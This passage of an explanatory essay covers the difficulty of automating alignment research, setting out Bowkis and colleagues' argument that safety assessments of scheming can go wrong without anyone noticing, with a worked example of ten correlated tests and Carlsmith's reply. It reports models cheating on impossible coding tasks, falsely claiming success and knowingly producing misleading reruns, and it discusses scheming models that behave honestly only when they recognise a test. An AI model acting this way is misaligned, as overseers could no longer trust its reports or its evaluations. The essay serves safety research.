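This is one person's account, without a count of how often each problem occurred. Greenblatt cautions that he gives AI unusually hard tasks and lets it work alone for long periods, which probably makes such problems more common. He gave about a 70% chance that they would be much rarer within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty. But he thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and programs can't help.

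### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026) that such tasks could lead a developer to release a dangerous model by mistake, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the research.

Bowkis and colleagues rely on two distinctions. The first, in terms taken from a 2024 post by Leike, is between *crisp* and *fuzzy* tasks. A crisp task has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on which answers meet them. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree. The second distinction is between tasks that are easy to supervise and tasks that are hard to supervise. People's judgement on hard-to-supervise tasks is *systematically* flawed, so asking more people doesn't help.

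A task can be fuzzy and still easy to supervise. Hardly anyone could define exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but almost everyone can tell whether a photograph shows one. Neither distinction describes how hard the task is to perform, so performing difficulty has to be considered separately:

| Task | Criteria | Judging | Performing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a photograph shows a bus | Fuzzy | Easy | Easy |
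| Find a training method that recovers most of the gap | Crisp | Easy, given the correct labels | Hard |
| Write a paper that experts on the question would accept | Fuzzy | Feasible for those experts | Hard |
| Decide how much a set of studies shows about a future model | Fuzzy | Hard | Unknown |

The last entry is unknown because we can't measure how often a performer succeeds without a judge who can recognise success. An agent might already do this task well without anyone being able to confirm it.

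Some crisp tasks take a long time to judge. Bowkis and colleagues count proving a mathematical result as crisp, but the graders in *Hard2Verify* spent a long time on each proof. Tasks that look crisp can also contain fuzzy decisions. An agent that tests a model for misbehaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to construct a realistic situation and how to interpret what the model does.

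### Errors that nobody detects

Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about what they call an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Researchers can't safely test this by giving the model an opportunity to do serious harm. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the model they want to release.

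Training agents on people's approval tends to leave mostly the errors that people miss. Human researchers make undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to find. Some may be unlike any human mistake. For instance, an agent might store an evaluation in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model being evaluated would know it was a test. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to read, and may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

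In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and physicists abandoned the idea only after experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity. But a developer who wrongly concludes that a model is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

The evidence for this argument is mostly indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. These figures show that models sometimes produce misleading work when they can't complete a task. But the figures include only cases the developers caught, so they don't measure how much misleading work goes unnoticed.

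### Ten studies that share an assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all support the conclusion that a model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI assistants behave.

Suppose a model passes ten tests for scheming. A model that isn't scheming always passes. If the theory behind the tests is right, each test independently catches a scheming model half the time. If the theory is wrong, which has a probability of 10%, the tests never catch one. A scheming model therefore passes any single test with probability

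0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55

Each study can correctly report this figure. A reader who treats the studies as independent will calculate that a scheming model passes all ten with probability 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%. The correct probability is

0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

or about 10%. If scheming had a probability of 50% before the tests, its probability afterwards is

*q* / (*q* + 1)

where *q* is the probability that a scheming model passes them all. The two readings lead to very different estimates of the risk:

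| Tests passed | Risk if read as independent | Risk allowing for the shared theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | 14% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 9.1% |

Passing ninety more tests of the same kind would hardly change the correct estimate of the risk, because a scheming model would pass them all if the theory were wrong. If the model passed a single test that doesn't depend on the theory and catches half of all scheming models, the estimate would fall from 9.2% to 4.8%.

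The estimate also depends heavily on how likely the theory is to be wrong. If that chance is 1%, the risk after ten tests is about 1.1%, and if it is 30%, the risk is about 23%. The shared theory is known in this example, but agents with the same weights and training may share mistakes that nobody has identified, and so may the people who review their work.

An agent could pick a few key studies to make the connections between them easier to trace. But as Bowkis and colleagues point out, people would then have to trust the agent's choice.

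### Training on a task that can be marked

Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train agents for work that people are bad at judging. One is to train them on a related task that can be graded reliably and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, a developer who wants agents to design experiments that reveal dishonesty could train them to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

This training can only be as good as the existing tests. If a model tells the truth whenever it recognises a test and lies otherwise, an agent could learn to predict the model's test results perfectly without ever learning that the model lies.

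The August study is somewhat encouraging because methods developed on several benchmarks also worked on one the agents hadn't seen. But that benchmark was also scored, so the study doesn't show whether skill carries over to work that has no score. The experiments on easy and hard questions had the same limitation.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on completed research too recent for them to have seen, much as Epoch AI did. These tests would cover only questions that people have managed to settle, so the results would be weaker evidence about how agents handle unsettled ones, unless researchers understood generalisation well enough to predict when it fails.

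### Breaking the work into parts

The other remedy is to divide a judgement that people can't make reliably into smaller ones that they can, for instance through debate. Some of the parts will still be fuzzy. For example, a judge may have to decide how far the results of an experiment on a small model deliberately trained to misbehave apply to a large model that wasn't. Dividing the judgement helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true of alignment research.

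The judge then has to put the parts back together. In the example of the ten tests, she could examine every study and correctly conclude each time that a scheming model would have a 55% chance of passing. A debater wouldn't find a false claim in the studies, because the mistake is in multiplying the probabilities. The debater could still object that the studies share a theory, and the judge might well understand the objection. But she would then have to estimate how likely the theory is to be wrong, and the risk could be 1% or 23% depending on her estimate.

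Bowkis and colleagues also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, so that people would have less to read and could examine it more closely. The condensed version would be scored by how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from it. However, a version that reproduced those conclusions perfectly would also reproduce any mistake they shared.

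### The case for optimism

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) argues that much alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Carlsmith expects more trouble with conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about it. He proposes automating experimental work first and using it to improve the methods for evaluating everything else, including scalable oversight and ways of detecting scheming. At this stage, the AI agents would only have to match top human experts, so people wouldn't need to judge superhuman work.

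Leike shares part of this hope. He and his colleagues chose weak-to-strong training for the April study partly because success there could help with fuzzier work. For example, better methods might let people train agents to plan research projects even with unreliable feedback on the plans.

For problems that already have good tests, the two automated-researcher studies support the first stage of Carlsmith's plan. It is less clear whether the later stages would follow in time. Carlsmith notes that companies have commercial reasons to solve the evaluation problem, because they also need to evaluate AI's work in other fields. But he warns that their solutions may arrive too late if AI speeds up its own development. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from a November report by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic has probably already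 crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Crossing it means that AI has roughly doubled the earlier pace of progress.

Bowkis and colleagues object that a safety assessment has to be right before the release, when later research may not have had a chance to correct it. They could still accept that people evaluate ordinary science well in the long run. Given their objection, Carlsmith's plan depends on whether experiments on weaker models can reveal the important mistakes early enough.

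Carlsmith also points out that people judge research partly by how it was produced. A reviewer trusts a colleague's paper more if she has reason to think the colleague was honestly trying to get it right, and she often lacks such evidence about an AI. But she can read an agent's whole transcript, and she could hardly follow a colleague's work that closely. Epoch AI's researchers could tell from the transcripts that the models knew their reruns were misleading. That took careful human reading, and in Greenblatt's experience, the AI reviewers that might take over this work are still too easily persuaded.
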